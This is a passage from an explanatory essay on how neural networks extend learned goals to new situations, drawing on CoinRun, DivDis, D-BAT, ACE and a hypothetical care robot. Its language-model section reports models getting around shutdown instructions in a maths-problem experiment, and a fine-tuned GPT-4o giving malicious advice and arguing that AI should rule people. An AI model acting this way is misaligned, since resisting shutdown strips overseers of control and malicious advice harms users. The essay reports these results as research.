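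The bias can also persist when the training rewards are evidence against it. In a maze where cheese always lay in the upper right corner, agents learned to go there. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed finding the cheese.

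### When only the seed changes

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds, which set a network's starting values and usually the order in which it sees its training data. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. The same thing happened when classifiers of eye disease received scans from a type of camera absent from their training data.

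Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data could give very different scores once a language model had learned to produce new kinds of answer. Combining several reward models helped, especially when the models differed from the first stage of training. But it didn't prevent every failure, because all the models shared some errors.

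These results don't fit the assumption that every extension is equally likely, even though chance plays a part. If errors were independent, combining enough models would remove most of them. Whether a failure varies with the seed also matters for safety, because a developer can find a failure that varies by training a second copy with a different seed and comparing the two. In CoinRun, a second copy would probably have run past the coin too.

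### Simplicity bias

One common explanation is that networks favour whichever feature is easiest to learn. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues designed a test of this using images that each join a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. If digits and photographs are then paired at random and the photograph determines the correct label, a network that relies on the digit will do no better than chance. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) found that ordinary training and two methods designed to resist misleading correlations all failed in this way. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) likewise reports that networks use only the simplest feature unless training pushes them to use others.

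Networks that adopt an unintended extension can do harm outside the laboratory. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. It was therefore least useful for untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

Which rule is easy to learn depends on the network. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared two networks on photographs that could be sorted in two ways. Ordinary training tended to lead a multilayer perceptron, which has a plain layered design, to one way of sorting them, and a ResNet18, which is designed for images, to the other. Changing a network's design can therefore change which rule it learns, much as changing the care robot's vocabulary changed which reward was simplest.

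### Training networks to disagree

Researchers can train several predictors that fit the old data but disagree about new cases, instead of accepting the first rule a network learns. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, gives one network several outputs, called heads, each of which must predict the training labels correctly. It also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting, because rewarding disagreement alone could produce two heads that use the same feature and give opposite answers.

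The method then selects a head by obtaining labels for the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most. By default it uses 16 examples and keeps the head that predicts the most labels correctly. One label was enough in the test with digits and photographs.

In a harder test, the training photographs showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which was 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks and 82.4% for DivDis. With complete correlations like this one, DivDis with four labels from the new setting also outperformed two other methods that used 128 labels.

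Lee and colleagues also describe a way to select a head without new labels. For the images of digits and photographs, a person can look at a heat map showing which part of the image each head relies on. But the person must already know that the photograph is the part that matters.

The unlabelled examples also affect the choice. Suppose the ward gives DivDis equal numbers of the four kinds of patient and asks for two heads. Among the rewards that fit the old record, only r1, which rewards reported comfort, and r2, which rewards a calm body, are independent of each other on these patients. The reward r3 requires both, so r1 gives a 1 to every patient that r3 does. DivDis should therefore find r1 and r2 but leave out r3.

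If a nurse who holds r3 then labels equal numbers of the two mixed cases, each head will get half of them right. An attentive designer would notice that neither head fits. A program that kept whichever head scored higher would have to break the tie, and the robot would start either coaxing or sedating its patients.

Benoit and colleagues prove a more general result about such gaps. For n new yes-or-no cases, there can be 2n − 1 predictors that differ so widely that any two agree on at most half the cases, yet none is right about more than half. In the care robot example, n = 2. Suppose the right reward gives 1 when there is at least one sign. Then r1 and r2 each get one mixed case right, r3 gets neither right, and no two of the three agree on more than one.

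The performance of both methods depended heavily on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues compared DivDis with D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree*, which trains each new network to contradict the earlier ones. D-BAT worked best when the misleading feature pointed to the wrong answer in every unlabelled example, and DivDis when it did so in half of them. Away from these proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. To choose between the methods, a designer has to know how often the misleading feature gives the wrong answer, which requires knowing some of the right answers.

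The best network design also varied with the unlabelled data. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy with two network designs and two sets of unlabelled photographs. The labelled training data were the same throughout, and guessing would give 50%.

| Unlabelled photographs | Multilayer perceptron | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Second set | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Training more than two predictors made no meaningful difference. The experiments assumed that someone could always pick the best predictor after training, so the failures came from the set of trained predictors rather than from the choice among them.

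### ACE and the second hypothesis

Armstrong moved from theory to similar experiments. In the labelled HappyFaces images, smiling faces have "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces have "SAD", so the labels could refer to the expression or to the word. An additional unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to produce both classifiers, after which a person can say which one is right.

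In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP episode 18, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that counting two features here is a human judgment. His example is images showing one zero above another, or one 1 above another. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but a network could classify the images using the upper left curve of either zero, or many other details. The useful candidates are "top" and "bottom" if the unlabelled images mix the top and bottom digits, but different candidates become useful if the images mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

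In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied their algorithm, ACE, to the coin game. The agent trained as before, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, receiving no rewards and recording its first 50 steps in each. ACE used these recordings to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at an image typical of each. The agent then practised with the chosen reward for 100,000 steps on the new kind of level.

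| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, using the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, using the reward a person chose | 71.7% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than one that always moved right, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and pits. The agent that used the average did better without a human having to choose. Averaging was a reasonable compromise here because an agent can often pick up a coin while heading right. The ward's case is harder because coaxing gains nothing if r2 is right, and sedation gains nothing if r1 is right.

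Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that the agent needed only one bit of human feedback. That is impressive, but the result depended on more information than that one bit. Ten new situations that can each be a success or a failure allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rewards, and one yes-or-no answer is guaranteed to rule out at most half of them. One bit was enough because the algorithm and the unlabelled levels had already reduced the possibilities to two.

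Outsiders couldn't check how ACE worked, since the paper describes it as proprietary. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* reports a related success. A classifier of tank pictures had learned to use brightness, and a second hypothesis, found using unlabelled pictures, classified the tank pictures correctly. A reader asked for technical details in order to assess the result. The later *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) treats the right generalisation as underspecified when a correlation in the training data is complete. Its method trains several concepts that fit those data but differ on some of the new inputs.

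### Language models

Language models are the best case for Thorstad's view, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can explain most human concepts. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered more questions between 88% and 95% of the time.

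A prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explaining to three models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. The models responded to the meaning of the instructions, as Thorstad would expect. But the same words affected some models much more than others, so understanding an instruction didn't ensure compliance.

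Naming a concept also does not ensure that a method will find it. In 2026 Anthropic published tests of methods for getting a language model to identify a concept such as the correctness of a solution. It altered a set of maths solutions so that some were flattering or differed in punctuation or tense, regardless of whether they were correct. Most methods found whichever feature was most salient, even when the prompt clearly stated the intended concept. Combining several predictors helped only sometimes. For example, one combination avoided sorting political claims by their political leaning but did no better on a set of online comments.

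Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over people. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same in both versions, so what the model learned depended on the reason the examples implied for writing it. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of using a limited amount of alignment data to prevent such unintended changes, and found a consistent trade-off between learning the new skill and preserving alignment.

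Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. When the models were tested on fictional dilemmas that they faced themselves, their misbehaviour fell almost to zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score but did less for the models' general behaviour, which showed no such improvement in separate audits.

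In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The improvements carried over to a benchmark they hadn't used in training and to audits with longer conversations. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured these failures, so somebody had decided beforehand what good behaviour was.

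These results suggest that how narrow the training examples look doesn't predict how broadly they will affect a network's behavior. Training on insecure code affected conversations about other subjects, while training on test-like dilemmas had little effect outside the test.

### New inputs and new features

Koen Holtman's example of a white cat raises doubt about how much these experiments show about refinement, because a classifier can encounter such a cat without changing its model. Holtman adds that in most neural networks the set of features is fixed and learning only adjusts the numbers. Armstrong replied that remedies for the problem of unfamiliar inputs may also work for the problem of changing models, and vice versa. He told AXRP that the two problems lie on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a change of ontology.

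Still, how a network responds to a repainted car may be a poor guide to how it would respond after its basic concepts changed. In CoinRun, the network received the same kind of image before and after the coin moved, and the researchers didn't alter its model between training and testing, so the experiment shows how a fixed network responds to new situations. The same is true of the tests with new cameras, pixelated images and birds on unusual backgrounds.

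ACE comes closer to refinement because its agent learns from images of the new levels to separate two rewards that it previously had no reason to distinguish. But the images contain the same coin, walls and monsters as in training, and the experiment neither adds a sensor nor replaces the features the agent uses to describe the game.

Language models usually learn in the opposite order from de Blanc's agent. They acquire most of their concepts from text before developers train them to behave well. A model trained on insecure code already had concepts of malice and of teaching, so the question was which of these concepts the examples would affect. Chen and colleagues' results with larger models don't test refinement either. They show that a training method works on another model, but they don't show that a goal survives when one model's concepts change.

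A more direct test would train a robot on patient reports alone, then add a heart monitor and let the robot rebuild its model without further rewards. Researchers could see whether it kept assigning reward to reports or began to treat a calm body as part of comfort. They could repeat the test with different seeds and network designs, and add the sensors in different orders. The barley-farming agent that learned new variables from an expert comes closest to this test, but it kept receiving correct rewards from its trials, so it could correct a bad extension.

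### Predictable and justified

If experiments on the ward showed a stable bias, with 99 networks in 100 adopting r1, the designers could plan for it by adding mixed cases to the training data or keeping the robot away from patients whose signs disagree. But the finding wouldn't be a reason to prefer r1, because networks can consistently adopt the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents did this when they ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

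A network's bias also does badly on the tests for a selection principle. The extension it favors can change with the network's design even when the patients and the old reward stay the same, as Benoit and colleagues showed with photographs. If a network favored reports because they are easier to detect, that preference would also fail the relevance test.

Developers kept the network designs that did well on new examples labelled by people, so the surviving biases may reflect human judgments about which similarities matter. This is a reasonable argument for trusting a network on cases like those in its track record, but a weaker one for trusting it on new distinctions. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not reliably predict which network would work best with DivDis or D-BAT. The network with the highest ImageNet score did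 markedly worse than the best choice on both of their main datasets.

Varied training works better, but someone has to decide what to vary. The researchers who moved the coin already knew that it mattered. Nobody would have expected varying the colour of the sky to help.

Daniel Filan, AXRP's interviewer, challenges Armstrong on this point by noting that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows longer every day, so any goal could in principle reverse once the blockchain reached a certain length. Armstrong replies that the number of possible extensions is always growing but the number of acceptable ones isn't, and that people can easily tell that the blockchain's length is irrelevant. He would ignore such a reversal unless something in a person's preferences or behaviour pointed to it.

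That advice is sensible, but it relies on people to judge which changes matter, and they can judge only the changes they have noticed. If every patient in the ward's unlabelled data had given their report freely, ACE would have no examples that separated free reports from coaxed ones. It could then offer the nurse a choice between reports and calm, the nurse could choose reports, and the robot could start coaxing patients.
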